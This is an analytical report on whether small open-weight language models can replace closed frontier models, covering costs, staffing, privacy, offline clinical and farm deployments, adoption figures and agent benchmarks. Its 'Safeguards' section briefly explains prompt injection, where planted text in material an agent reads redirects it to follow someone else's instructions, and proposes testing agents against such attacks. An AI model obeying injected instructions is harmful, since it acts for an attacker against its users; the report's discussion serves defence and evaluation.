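Some firms have enough requests to keep their own hardware busy. The American telecoms company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models, with a target of 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). That averages 520,000 tokens per second, four times the output in Pope's example. The real margin is smaller, since AT&T's total presumably includes prompts, which a GPU processes much faster than it generates text. Any firm can check whether it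 has enough requests from a log of how many arrive each hour and how many overlap.

### The staff a firm would need

A firm that builds on several small models has to select, adapt and host them, and test each one on its own work. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium, told Kulp that using an open model means making many decisions early on, including how to host it and what to use it for first. Tanium has been evaluating Inkling and found it as good as closed models on some tasks, but still had questions about governance.

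Executives told Wang and colleagues that scarce staff was one of their main reasons for preferring closed models. Large companies in the survey had moved away from fine-tuning towards writing better prompts and sending different tasks to different models. The executives reported that the total costs of open and closed models were converging and that, where closed models cost more, their greater ability justified the price.

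Staff are largely a fixed cost, so this argument is much stronger for small firms. 机器之心 reports that Tinder's projected annual AI spending rose from $1 million in January 2026 to $10 million in July. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and open models halved Tinder's bill, the savings would pay for 25 engineers. A firm that spends $20,000 a year on AI would save enough for two and a half weeks of one engineer's time. Iz Beltagy of Ai2, which publishes open models, told Kulp that considering them becomes "a no-brainer" once a company has substantial traffic and data from its users.

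Firms that use hosted open models don't have to run servers, but they still have to choose and test the models. Closed models need testing too. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In 47% of cases, the company had replaced the model in a working application within the past year. Of these replacements, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month, while only 13% were close to a change of settings. A firm with five small models may have to do this work for each one, though a firm with one frontier model also faces it whenever it wants the newest version.

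Few large companies get the simplicity of using a single model. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% were using or testing at least three model families. A fair comparison would record the hours that similar firms spend over a year on selecting, tuning, hosting and testing models under each approach, but Marshall's survey covers only replacing them.

### Safeguards

People who attack AI systems keep changing their methods. A large provider can employ specialists to study these methods, learn from attempts against all its customers and update its protections for everyone at once, which a firm with thirty employees cannot do. One method is prompt injection, which places text in material that an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), calls Opus 5 Anthropic's "least prompt injectable model yet". The comparison is with earlier Anthropic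 models, so it doesn't show how Opus 5 compares with a small open-weight model in a well-designed harness.

About 80% of the executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues were comfortable using models hosted directly by the labs, up from about 40% in March 2024. To the researchers' surprise, some named data security as a reason to prefer closed models. These answers show how much executives trust the labs, but they don't establish that the labs are secure.

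Belcak and colleagues don't include safety among the opposing views they answer, and *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* leaves safety-critical judgement to large models. Others see running a model privately as a protection in itself. Falconer (2026), who works for the data software company Confluent, points out in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that firms in healthcare, law and finance often cannot send data to an outside service. A firm can also set limits in the harness, whichever model it uses. A useful test would run the same attacks on the same agent with each model, using the provider's protections for the closed model and only those a small firm could realistically build for the open one.

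Anthropic's chief executive has security worries about some open models, but in *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that is valuable to businesses.

### Closed models that are small or cheap

A firm can also cut its spending by choosing a cheaper model from its current provider. Hallie recommends smaller Claude models for routine work, such as edits the user can describe precisely, and says they save money there without lowering quality. On a hard task, a larger model may cost less in total because it needs fewer steps, although Hallie's graphs of this are illustrations rather than measurements. In its 2025 survey, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) found that closed models below the frontier offered increasingly good performance for their price.

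These cheaper models weaken the cost argument for small open ones, because the customer still benefits from shared hardware and needs no one to run a server. But choosing them for routine calls means accepting much of what Belcak and colleagues argue, namely that such calls do not need a frontier model. The customer also gives up some of the general ability that justified a large model. A cheaper model's resistance to attack needs separate testing, because Cherny's statement about Opus 5 does not cover Anthropic's smaller models.

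Competition from open models also affects customers who never use them. The analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) that open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge, even without winning much of the market.

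## Why organisations run their own models: private data, continuity and offline use

An organisation can have good reasons to run its own model even when a closed one scores higher. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, a study of software that finds phrases such as "no fracture" in radiology reports, describes the trade-off. The open-weight models scored below OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3 Chat, and a hospital has to provide the machines to run them, but it then controls where its data goes and which model version it uses. Advocates of self-hosting think this control often matters more than the difference in scores.

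### Data that has to stay inside

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built into its patient records system. When a doctor asks a question, the software adds the patient's age, allergies, medicines and up to 20 clinical documents to the prompt and sends it to a model on the hospital's own server. No patient data leaves the hospital's network. Over five months, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with the assistant, and more than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly. The study measured adoption and deliberately left out clinical outcomes and time saved.

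The model, Qwen3-235B, is large, and the server cost $400,000. The server can handle two requests a second, so the assistant's 100 or so conversations a day use little of its capacity, although the hospital also uses it for research and automated coding. Griot and colleagues acknowledge that most hospitals could not afford such a server. Citing other research, they say that smaller models now do comparably well at finding and summarising clinical information, on hardware that costs under $50,000.

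University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany runs Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 90 billion parameters, on a server with a single data-centre GPU. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, surveyed the system's users two months after launch. Of the 91 who gave complete answers, 40 said the system saved them at least half an hour a week. However, 34 criticised the quality of its answers, including 12 who complained of false ones, such as invented references. Fewer than a third of registered users took part, and those who liked the system may have been more willing to answer.

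Businesses also have confidential records. *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation* (Reider, Döring and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for small and medium-sized manufacturers that cannot afford simulation experts. The system takes a log of when each machine started and finished each job and writes a program that simulates the production line. It uses Qwen3.6-27B, which runs locally at 16 bits in about 56 GB of GPU memory, so a firm could keep its production data on one workstation. Each simulation took about two hours to produce. The simulations reproduced the failure rate in all three test periods and the throughput in two. The test data came from a public recording of a miniature factory, and a real firm's logs may be messier.

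Some organisations have no choice about where their data goes. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. But many privacy rules allow the use of an outside provider. According to Mozilla, closed services now include by default SOC 2 reports (an auditor's examination of the provider's security), support for HIPAA (the American health privacy law) and "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store customers' prompts or the replies.

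A private contract with a model provider is enough for a clinic whose rules require an audited supplier and a signed agreement, but not for one that may not send records outside its own network. A firm that only has to keep data within its country can also rent servers there and run an open model on them. Anyone who cites privacy as the reason for self-hosting should be able to name the rule that using a provider under contract would break.

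Self-hosted systems can also leak data. If an agent on a hospital's server uses an outside search engine, the search terms leave the hospital, and they may include a patient's symptoms. To avoid this risk, Griot and colleagues copied the medical literature they needed onto the hospital's own systems and ran the searches there. A server that records every prompt also accumulates confidential text that the hospital has to protect. Kulp advises companies to take extra care over where they download models from, because of the danger of malware.

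### Prices, terms and access

A company that rents a model depends on the provider's prices, terms and plans. Falconer thinks the main danger for a business is becoming so tied to one provider that it can no longer afford to leave. A company that holds the weights can keep using the model if the vendor closes, is sold or changes its terms. Software companies also worry that their supplier may become a competitor. Fitz Nowlan, who oversees AI at the software company SmartBear, told Kulp that open-weight models avoid this risk.

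Open weights give customers some protection against price rises, even if they never run a server. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla records as the first such rise for an open model. Customers who objected could look for another company hosting the same weights at a lower price. When a closed model's developer raises its price, customers have to pay it or test and switch to a different model.

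Keeping a local copy also protects an organisation from changes to the model. Reider and colleagues complain that cloud providers update their models continuously without saying what has changed, so a process that worked last month may behave differently today. A local model's answers to the same prompt can still vary from run to run.

The benefit of keeping a model unchanged depends on how often its owner would have replaced it anyway. Nearly half of the people in Marshall's survey said their firm had replaced its model within a year, and such a firm gains little from being able to keep an old version. A hospital that must recheck its system after every change gains much more, because it can choose when to do that work.

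The Magdeburg hospital chose Llama, a model family that Kulp says Meta has since sidelined. The hospital can keep using its copy for as long as its hardware lasts, whereas customers of a closed model lose access when the provider switches it off. But nobody is obliged to improve the old model, and the hospital would have to choose, test and install a successor itself.

Organisations that hold a model's weights still depend on outsiders in some ways. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Harman Kaur of Tanium told Kulp that Chinese open-weight models "tend to perform better", but was unsure whether Tanium wanted to offer them to its customers. Nowlan thinks political bias in a Chinese model matters little when the job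 is to call tools in the right order. Firms that rule out Chinese models lose fewer options among small models than among the largest, because American or European companies build most of the main small families.

Political decisions can also affect open models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning them during the summer of 2026 and decided against it. After a ban, companies would still have the files they had downloaded but might legally have to stop using them. Restrictive licences similarly make a company's use of a model depend on the licensor's terms.

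For most enterprises, the practical way to get an open-weight model is through Hugging Face, according to Zeus Kerravala, an analyst quoted by Gillin. The site hosts more than 3 million models, and Gillin reports that NVIDIA bought it in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. A company can depend on the site less by keeping its own copies of the weights, the licence and the software needed to run the model, but it would still need a source for the next model.

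### Clinics, schools and farms without a reliable connection

In rural Uganda, a midwife or clinical officer may have to manage a difficult birth hours from the nearest hospital, with no senior doctor to call. Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* describes EaseHealth, an Android app that Crane AI Labs built for such workers. The app runs a speech recogniser and a fine-tuned version of MedGemma 4B, Google's small medical model, entirely on the phone. It draws on Uganda's national clinical guidelines and gives warning signs, suggested checks and a confidence score. The developers left out drug doses because a wrong dose could do serious harm.

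Crane AI Labs tested the app at 15 health facilities in Luweero District, on Samsung A16 phones with 8 GB of memory. An answer took about 40 seconds. 268 health workers agreed to take part, and they recorded at least 87 assessments offline over five days. That is about one for every three workers, or slightly more than one per facility per day.

One midwife consulted the app during a complicated four-hour delivery, and it flagged a risk of eclampsia, a condition that causes seizures. The midwife checked for it and ruled it out, and the mother delivered safely. The case shows that the app could work offline under pressure and that a midwife thought it worth consulting, but because the warning was a false alarm, it is not evidence of better care. Crane AI Labs also reports that better prompts and filters cut invented content by 62%, but without the starting rate, we can't tell how much remains.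 The account comes from the company that makes MedGemma, and the test was designed to show feasibility, not to measure patients' health.

The main obstacle to wider use was that most of the health workers' own phones had too little memory to run the model. Last Mile Health's *AI in service of community health* (2026) warns that tools requiring a stable internet connection or a modern smartphone fail where people most need them. Cloud models therefore won't work in many villages, nor will the many local models that need a modern smartphone.

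Smaller models need less memory but leave other problems. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs Gemma 4 on a tablet. Switching to the smaller E2B version lowers the minimum memory from 6 GB to 4 GB. The assistant's developers measured speed only on an expensive tablet, and the cheaper devices clinics would probably use will be slower. The system works only in English, although its intended users speak Swahili. Other language models graded its answers, and the developers name the lack of a study with working midwives as the most important gap. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar maternal-health assistant answered in a median of 14.3 seconds on a 6 GB Android phone. The app also uploaded its records correctly once the phone was back online. These tests used a handset and a benchmark and did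 not involve patients.

Offline systems for schools are at much the same stage. *Arapai* (2026) presents a mathematics tutor for Ugandan schools in which a quantized model writes the explanations and a rule-based program marks the pupils' answers. This division is sensible because the program can check a sum exactly, while a small language model may get it wrong. Reviewers at four national events in Uganda approved of the design, which suggests that schools might accept the tutor but does not show that pupils learn more from it.

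In *Evaluating Small Language Models for Agentic On-Farm Decision Support Systems*, Liu, Yang and Hostens (2025) tested 20 small open models on one 16 GB GPU, about what a dairy farm might realistically own. They found the results promising, but concluded that the models still needed fine-tuning for questions about dairy farming and did less well on tasks beyond standard database queries and Python code. Narrower tools have progressed further, and Mozilla's report mentions farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal.

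### What to compare an offline model with

Frontier models score higher than small ones, but a midwife with no signal cannot use one. The obvious comparison for a small offline model is therefore with what the midwife would do without any model. This standard is easier to meet than matching a frontier model, but a small model can still fail it, because a wrong answer can delay a referral and even a right one takes 40 seconds of the midwife's attention.

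*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to use their electronic records with or without a language model assistant, and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the assistant may have made no difference. The trial found no sign of harm.

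Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement, and an assistant might do more for a health worker who has less training or sicker patients. The trial also did not compare models of different sizes. But its results are a reason for caution about claiming that any competent model must be better than none. If clinicians with an assistant did not get clearly better results in a trial of this size, a few dozen offline assessments cannot establish that a phone app improves care.

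*LLMersion* (2026), which proposes a local AI system for learning languages at home, discusses an earlier education programme, One Laptop per Child, which distributed millions of computers at about $200 each. In a randomised study of 318 rural schools in Peru, the programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but after fifteen months researchers found no measurable effect on test scores in mathematics or language. *LLMersion* attributes this to the software of the time, which could display content but could not hold a conversation or correct a pupil's sentence. Small language models can now do both, but another trial is needed to show whether that raises test scores.

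People without an internet connection can sometimes reach a remote model by phone instead of running one offline. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a telephone service that connects rural health workers to generative AI. PATH, a global health organisation, works on it with Viamo, whose platform serves people who have a simple mobile phone and no internet connection. The caller needs only enough signal for a voice call, and the model can be as large as the operator can afford. For a health worker whose phone is not powerful enough to run EaseHealth, a hotline may be the more realistic choice.

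Large remote models have done well compared with the help available locally. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. According to a summary by CHW Central (2026), the models generally gave better answers at far lower cost, though they did slightly worse in the local language. None of the five would fit on a phone, so the result supports connected services more than offline ones. The study also assessed written answers rather than patients' health, and the Kenyan trial suggests that good advice does not necessarily lead to better health.

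Farm advice services have also used models that need an internet connection. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five early services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A study of 800 farmers found high satisfaction. Spoken replies were slow, and the developers shortened the delay partly by moving the servers into the farmers' country. A farmer with a patchy connection may therefore benefit from a model that runs nearby, even if not on the phone.

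A fair trial of an offline assistant would compare it with current practice and, where there is phone signal, with a hotline. It should also include a group given only a searchable copy of the national guidelines on their phones. EaseHealth relies on such guidelines, so any benefit might come partly from having them at hand rather than from the model.

### How common self-hosting is

The adoption figure that journalists quote most often comes from Vercel's gateway, where the share of traffic going to open-weight models has risen very fast:

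| Month | Share of gateway tokens | Share of gateway spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | not given |
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

The December figure comes from Gillin and the August ones from Vaughan-Nichols. The rest are in Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The token share had passed 70% by mid-October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

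These numbers show that developers are switching to open-weight models, but they are weak evidence about self-hosting. A hospital that runs a model on its own server has no reason to send requests through Vercel's gateway. The figures also include open models of every size, and much of the growth came from DeepSeek, whose share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 22.6% in June, more than three quarters of the open-weight total. In July a single DeepSeek model handled nearly a fifth of all tokens, and DeepSeek took much of its new traffic from Google in personal-assistant apps. A developer who switches from Google to DeepSeek through the gateway pays less but still sends users' data to an outside company.

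Open-weight models appear less widely used when measured by companies instead of tokens. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June. Kulp found in August that such models were still "far from the norm" in large companies, although they were more popular in heavily regulated industries. Scott Likens of the consulting firm PwC told Kulp that clients often asked about open models but were not yet using them at scale. In Wang and colleagues' survey of senior executives, 78% said their companies used OpenAI's models in production. These findings are compatible with the token counts, because a few applications with heavy traffic can account for most tokens even if most companies have not switched models.

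Developers report much wider use than executives do. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed developers who add AI to their applications, and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. About 40% of all the developers surveyed therefore had an open model in production and 45% had a closed one, a smaller gap than the one between the production rates.

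Large enterprises have more money and staff for running models than small businesses, but they are only slightly more likely to get open models into production. SlashData found that the production rate for closed models rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rises only from 53% to 57%. SlashData attributes this more to missing infrastructure than to model quality. Business Standard (2026) reports that AI projects reach production 67% of the time with support from an established vendor and 33% of the time when companies build everything themselves. Companies may attempt their most unusual projects in-house, which would explain part of that gap.

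The difficulty developers cited most often in the survey was infrastructure costs, at 27%, followed by security, privacy or compliance, at 26% overall and 39% in South Asia. Only 17% said that the models did not perform well enough. Privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model locally, but a company that does so has to secure the system itself.

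## How far small models fall short on agent tasks

In tests as agents, the best small models match a frontier model from 2025 on short tasks with clear steps. They fall behind newer frontier models on real business software, and they almost never finish long tasks with constraints that apply throughout. Few developers in SlashData's survey complained about how well open models perform, but they were judging models of every size on all kinds of work.

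### AgentFloor's six tiers

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, on 30 tasks. The tasks form six tiers of five, and each tier adds a new demand. All the tasks use the same eight tools, for actions such as searching records, comparing them, checking a constraint and submitting a decision. The records are invented and held in the computer's memory, so runs don't differ because a website changed or an outside service failed.

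A run either passes or fails. To pass, a model has to give the right answer, make the required tool calls and avoid errors such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. It also has to put each call in the output field meant for tool calls, because a correct call written as ordinary text doesn't count. The harness allows one step in the lowest tier and ten in the highest.

The study covers 16,542 scored runs. Each small model attempted every task 25 times, and GPT-5 attempted each at least nine times. The table compares matching runs of GPT-5 and Gemma 4 26B, the small model with the best overall score.

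| Tier | What the task requires | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow an instruction without tools | 100.0% | 80.0% | +20.0 (+8.9 to +33.3) |
| A | Make one tool call | 100.0% | 97.8% | +2.2 (0.0 to +6.7) |
| B | Use the result of one call in a second | 73.3% | 82.2% | −8.9 (−24.4 to +6.7) |
| C | Choose the next step according to a result | 53.3% | 51.1% | +2.2 (−13.3 to +17.8) |
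| D | Combine several sources that may conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% | −2.2 (−20.0 to +15.6) |
| E | Plan a long task under lasting constraints | 0.0% | 10.2% | −10.2 (−18.4 to −2.0) |
| All | | 60.0% | 59.6% | +0.4 (−5.1 to +5.8) |

An ordinary significance test can miss a difference because the sample is small, so a failure to find one doesn't show that two models are equally good. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore decided in advance to call Gemma and GPT-5 equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within ±10 percentage points. The overall interval ran from −4.0 to +5.1, so the models met this standard. The only individual tier to meet it was single tool calls. In tiers B, C and D, the intervals are so wide that Gemma could be much worse than GPT-5 or somewhat better.

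Ten points is a wide margin for a business, since it would mean 200 more failures each month for the wholesaler with 2,000 monthly invoices. The measured interval is narrower, but it applies only to this mix of tasks.

### Where the overall tie comes from

GPT-5 lost points in the lowest tier on only one task, summarising an incident. It paraphrased the source in technical vocabulary, but the scoring program checked for particular keywords. Karmakar and Chatterjee count this as a real failure because smaller models passed the same check. Without that task, GPT-5 would lead by 61.7% to 58.6%.

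The overall score also weights every tier equally, but few real workloads are spread evenly across the tiers. An operator whose agent mostly makes single calls could expect GPT-5 and Gemma to do equally well. An operator who needs long plans would find both unusable, since GPT-5 passed 5 of 49 runs in the top tier and Gemma passed none. In their failed runs there, GPT-5 often gave up early and Gemma often ran out of steps.

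Five tasks per tier is a small sample. Ministral 3 8B scored 16% on long-horizon planning, higher than GPT-5, but a model would get that score by solving one of the five tasks in four of its five wordings. The 125 runs in each tier are probably little more informative than 25 would be. The researchers set the models to pick the most probable token each time, and most of the small models' scores are multiples of 4%, as they would be if all five repeats of a wording passed or failed together.

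GPT-5 is also the only closed model in the comparison, and it dates from August 2025. By October 2026, researchers were testing GPT-5.6. The tie therefore shows that a small model caught up with an older frontier model on these tasks, but it does not measure the gap between the small model and the current frontier model.

### Size is a poor guide to reliability

The next table gives the success rates of six other models in all their standard runs, in per cent.

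| Model | A0 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 44 | 68 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 92 | 76 | 72 | 20 | 36 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 24 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 96 | 72 | 36 | 9 | 0 |

Karmakar and Chatterjee also looked for the smallest model that they could be 95% confident succeeds at least 80% of the time. This was a 4-billion-parameter model for instructions without tools and a 3-billion-parameter model for single tool calls. No small model met the standard for two linked calls. In the top three tiers, no small model met even a 60% standard, and GPT-5's scores were also too low to meet it.

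Ministral 3 14B scored below the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 in every tier. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of single calls but only 16% of the two-call tasks. The researchers suspect that its tool-call format didn't fit the software that ran it, so the low score may reflect the set-up rather than a limit on the model's ability. A business could have the same problem, so it should test the exact combination of model file and software it plans to use.

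Changes to the prompt had equally uneven effects. Telling Ministral 3 8B that it must call the submission tool raised its score on one long task from 0 of 5 runs to 5 of 5, but the same instruction did not help four other models. Telling models to plan first, then act, then submit lowered the overall scores of all four models tested by 5 to 33 points. Yang and colleagues improved a small model's results by giving it a detailed plan, but their optimiser wrote that plan, while this prompt made each model write its own.

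### Why small differences grow over a long task

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Under these assumptions, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time. A model that gets 95% right finishes 36% of the time, so a 4-point difference per step becomes a 46-point difference per task. At 50 steps, the two completion rates are 61% and 8%. To finish a 20-step task 90% of the time, a model would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

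Real agents break these assumptions in ways that can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic. It is too pessimistic when agents recover from their errors. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent ordering an iPad through a company's software. The agent sent badly formatted requests, some to addresses that didn't exist, then worked around the errors and completed the order.

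Failures also tend to cluster in hard tasks. If every step succeeds in half of an agent's tasks, and each step succeeds 90% of the time in the other half, the average is still 95% per step. But the agent finishes 56% of 20-step tasks, compared with 36% if every step had a 95% chance of success. However, an early mistake can spoil later steps. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record may carry out the next ten steps correctly and still refund the wrong person.

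AgentFloor's results suggest that long tasks are harder than the formula implies. GPT-5 passed 97.8% of single-call tasks. If linking calls added no difficulty, it would pass about 96% of tasks with two linked calls, but it passed 82%. Carrying a result from one step into the next seems to be difficult in itself, so an operator can't estimate success on a long task by testing the steps separately.

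### Real business software

Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow, a business software company, tested agents on 729 tasks in three working systems: ServiceNow's own platform for IT support, GitLab for software development, and ERPNext for managing a company's operations. Most tasks need only a few requests to one system. The agents used a fixed set of tools, a web browser, or a terminal in which they wrote commands that contacted the system directly. The main experiments used closed models, and a further experiment added two small open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

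| Way of working | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool catalogue | 23.4 | 31.9 | 37.1 |
| Web browser | 25.0 | 34.8 | 68.9 |
| Terminal | 46.1 | 54.5 | 77.5 |

All three models did best with the terminal, where the two small models trailed Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 31 and 23 points. Across 729 tasks, gaps that large can't be explained by chance. The gaps were wider in the browser, where an agent has to read large descriptions of each page and click through it.

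The tool catalogue appears to narrow the gap to 14 and 5 points. Bechard and colleagues suggest that ready-made tools help weaker models because the models don't have to work out how to contact the system. That may be part of the reason, but the catalogue also limited the stronger model. On ServiceNow's platform, it lacked tools for jobs such as ordering an item or reading a dashboard chart, which put 210 of the 330 tasks there out of reach. ERPNext gives a fairer test because its tools covered all but ten of 207 tasks. Gemma completed 30.4% of tasks there, Qwen 48.3% and Gemini 62.8%, so most of the gap returns.

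These tasks are short, yet the small models did much worse than AgentFloor suggests they would. One likely reason is that an agent in a real system has to discover how the system works, while AgentFloor supplies eight simple tools. Another is that the small models were compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026 and is newer than GPT-5, the comparison model in AgentFloor.

All the models also ran in a general-purpose harness. A firm that repeats one workflow may be able to close much of the gap by adapting the harness to it, as Yang and colleagues did for budget requests, but a firm that wants a general office assistant should expect results closer to those in the table.

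### Small models alone, with tools and in teams

Many small firms can't run even a 27-billion-parameter model. In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang and Brorsson (2026) tested 27 open models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer on 20 sets of financial tasks, such as answering questions about company reports, judging credit risk and classifying news. They ran each model in three set-ups: answering directly, working as an agent with a calculator and two search tools, and working as a team in which a supervisor passed the task to one of three specialists.

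| Set-up | Runs with a usable answer | Quality relative to the model alone | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 99.67% | 0 | 2,356 |
| One agent with tools | 79.92% | +4.85 | 8,040 |
| Team of agents | 72.01% | +0.36 | 14,618 |

Tools improved the quality of the answers, but one run in five produced no usable answer. Some runs failed because the agents reasoned at length and accumulated results until the prompt outgrew the context window. Using teams of agents barely improved quality and added new kinds of failure, because the supervisor sometimes didn't hand over the task or the handover broke down.

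Tools helped most with question answering, summaries and credit risk, while models working alone remained competitive at classifying text and picking out names. The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, failed to run as an agent on most tasks. Wang and Brorsson recommend falling back to the model without tools when the agent gets stuck. That would restore the completion rate, but users would need to know which answers the model gave without a calculation or a search.

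The study didn't include a large model, so it doesn't show how far these models fall short of one. Many of the models tested, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, are also old by late 2026, and newer small models have had more training in tool use. The results are therefore better evidence about which set-up to choose than about what a current 8-billion-parameter model can do.

### Agents in other languages

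In the GAIA2 benchmark, an agent handles a simulated person's email, calendar and other phone apps. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, translated much of it into ten languages, including Spanish, Turkish, Hindi and Japanese. Their main measure is pass@3, the share of tasks an agent completes in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
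|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 (large, open) | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

In English, Gemma 4 31B did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat it by 31 points on business software, so no single number describes the gap between the two models. The results may differ partly because pass@3 favors inconsistent models by requiring only one success in three attempts. The tasks and the harness were also different.

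Every agent did worse outside English. The two dense small models lost about 12 points, about as much as the far larger Kimi 2.6, and the closed models lost 9 or 10. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion parameters per token, lost the most.

Caciolai and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3.5, with one attempt per task. Across all eleven languages, the 397-billion-parameter model averaged 20.0%, the dense 27-billion-parameter model 18.1% with about a fifteenth of the parameters, and the 35B-A3B model 10.5%. English led the other languages by 8.1 points in the 35B-A3B model and 12.7 in the largest, so the researchers conclude that the gap doesn't close with scale. However, the largest model also had a higher English score. As a share of that score, the gap was nearly the same in both models, at about 45% for 35B-A3B and 40% for the largest.

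Some of the measured loss comes from faulty translations and the grader. The researchers examined Claude Opus 4.7's failures and attributed 55% of its gap to the model, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the grader. They didn't publish a similar breakdown for the small models.

The study leaves out models and languages that matter for low-resource deployment. It excluded models below 9 billion parameters, the ones that fit on a phone, because they so rarely produced valid tool calls in its harness. Its ten languages don't include Swahili, which the users of the midwives' assistant in Zanzibar speak. For the open models, up to 44% of runs in Hindi and 34% in Japanese exceeded a context window of 131,000 tokens. The researchers rescored the runs that had failed for this reason using a longer window, which may need more memory than a deployer with one graphics card has.

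### What step limits do to a score

The limit at which a benchmark stops an agent can change the ranking. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, using a security benchmark called CTI-REALM. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent reads about a cyberattack, works out which logs recorded it, searches them and writes a rule that would detect the attack. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the final detection counts for 65% of it.

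Under the published rules, an agent that reaches 70 messages is stopped and scores zero for the whole task, including any stages it had completed. DeepSeek-V4-flash reached the limit in 12 of the 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 once it had enough messages to finish. Garg and colleagues tested 26 models and raised the limit to 300 where a model needed it. The table shows the small models and two closed models.

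| Model | Score | Searches per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 0.69 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 0.68 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.68 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.49 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.27 | 2.7 |

Qwen3.8-27B did as well as Claude Opus 5 on a task with many dependent steps, at a fifth of the cost. This is the best result for a small model in any of these studies. Their scores differed by 0.01, which is not a meaningful gap because two runs of another model in the study differed by 0.04. Qwen made about twice as many searches as Opus, so a tight limit on searches would hurt it more.

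The limit doesn't explain the weaker results. Gemma 4 31B finished every task within 70 messages and still scored 0.52. The setting that makes it reason at length before answering mattered more. This is off by default, and without it the model scored 0.39.

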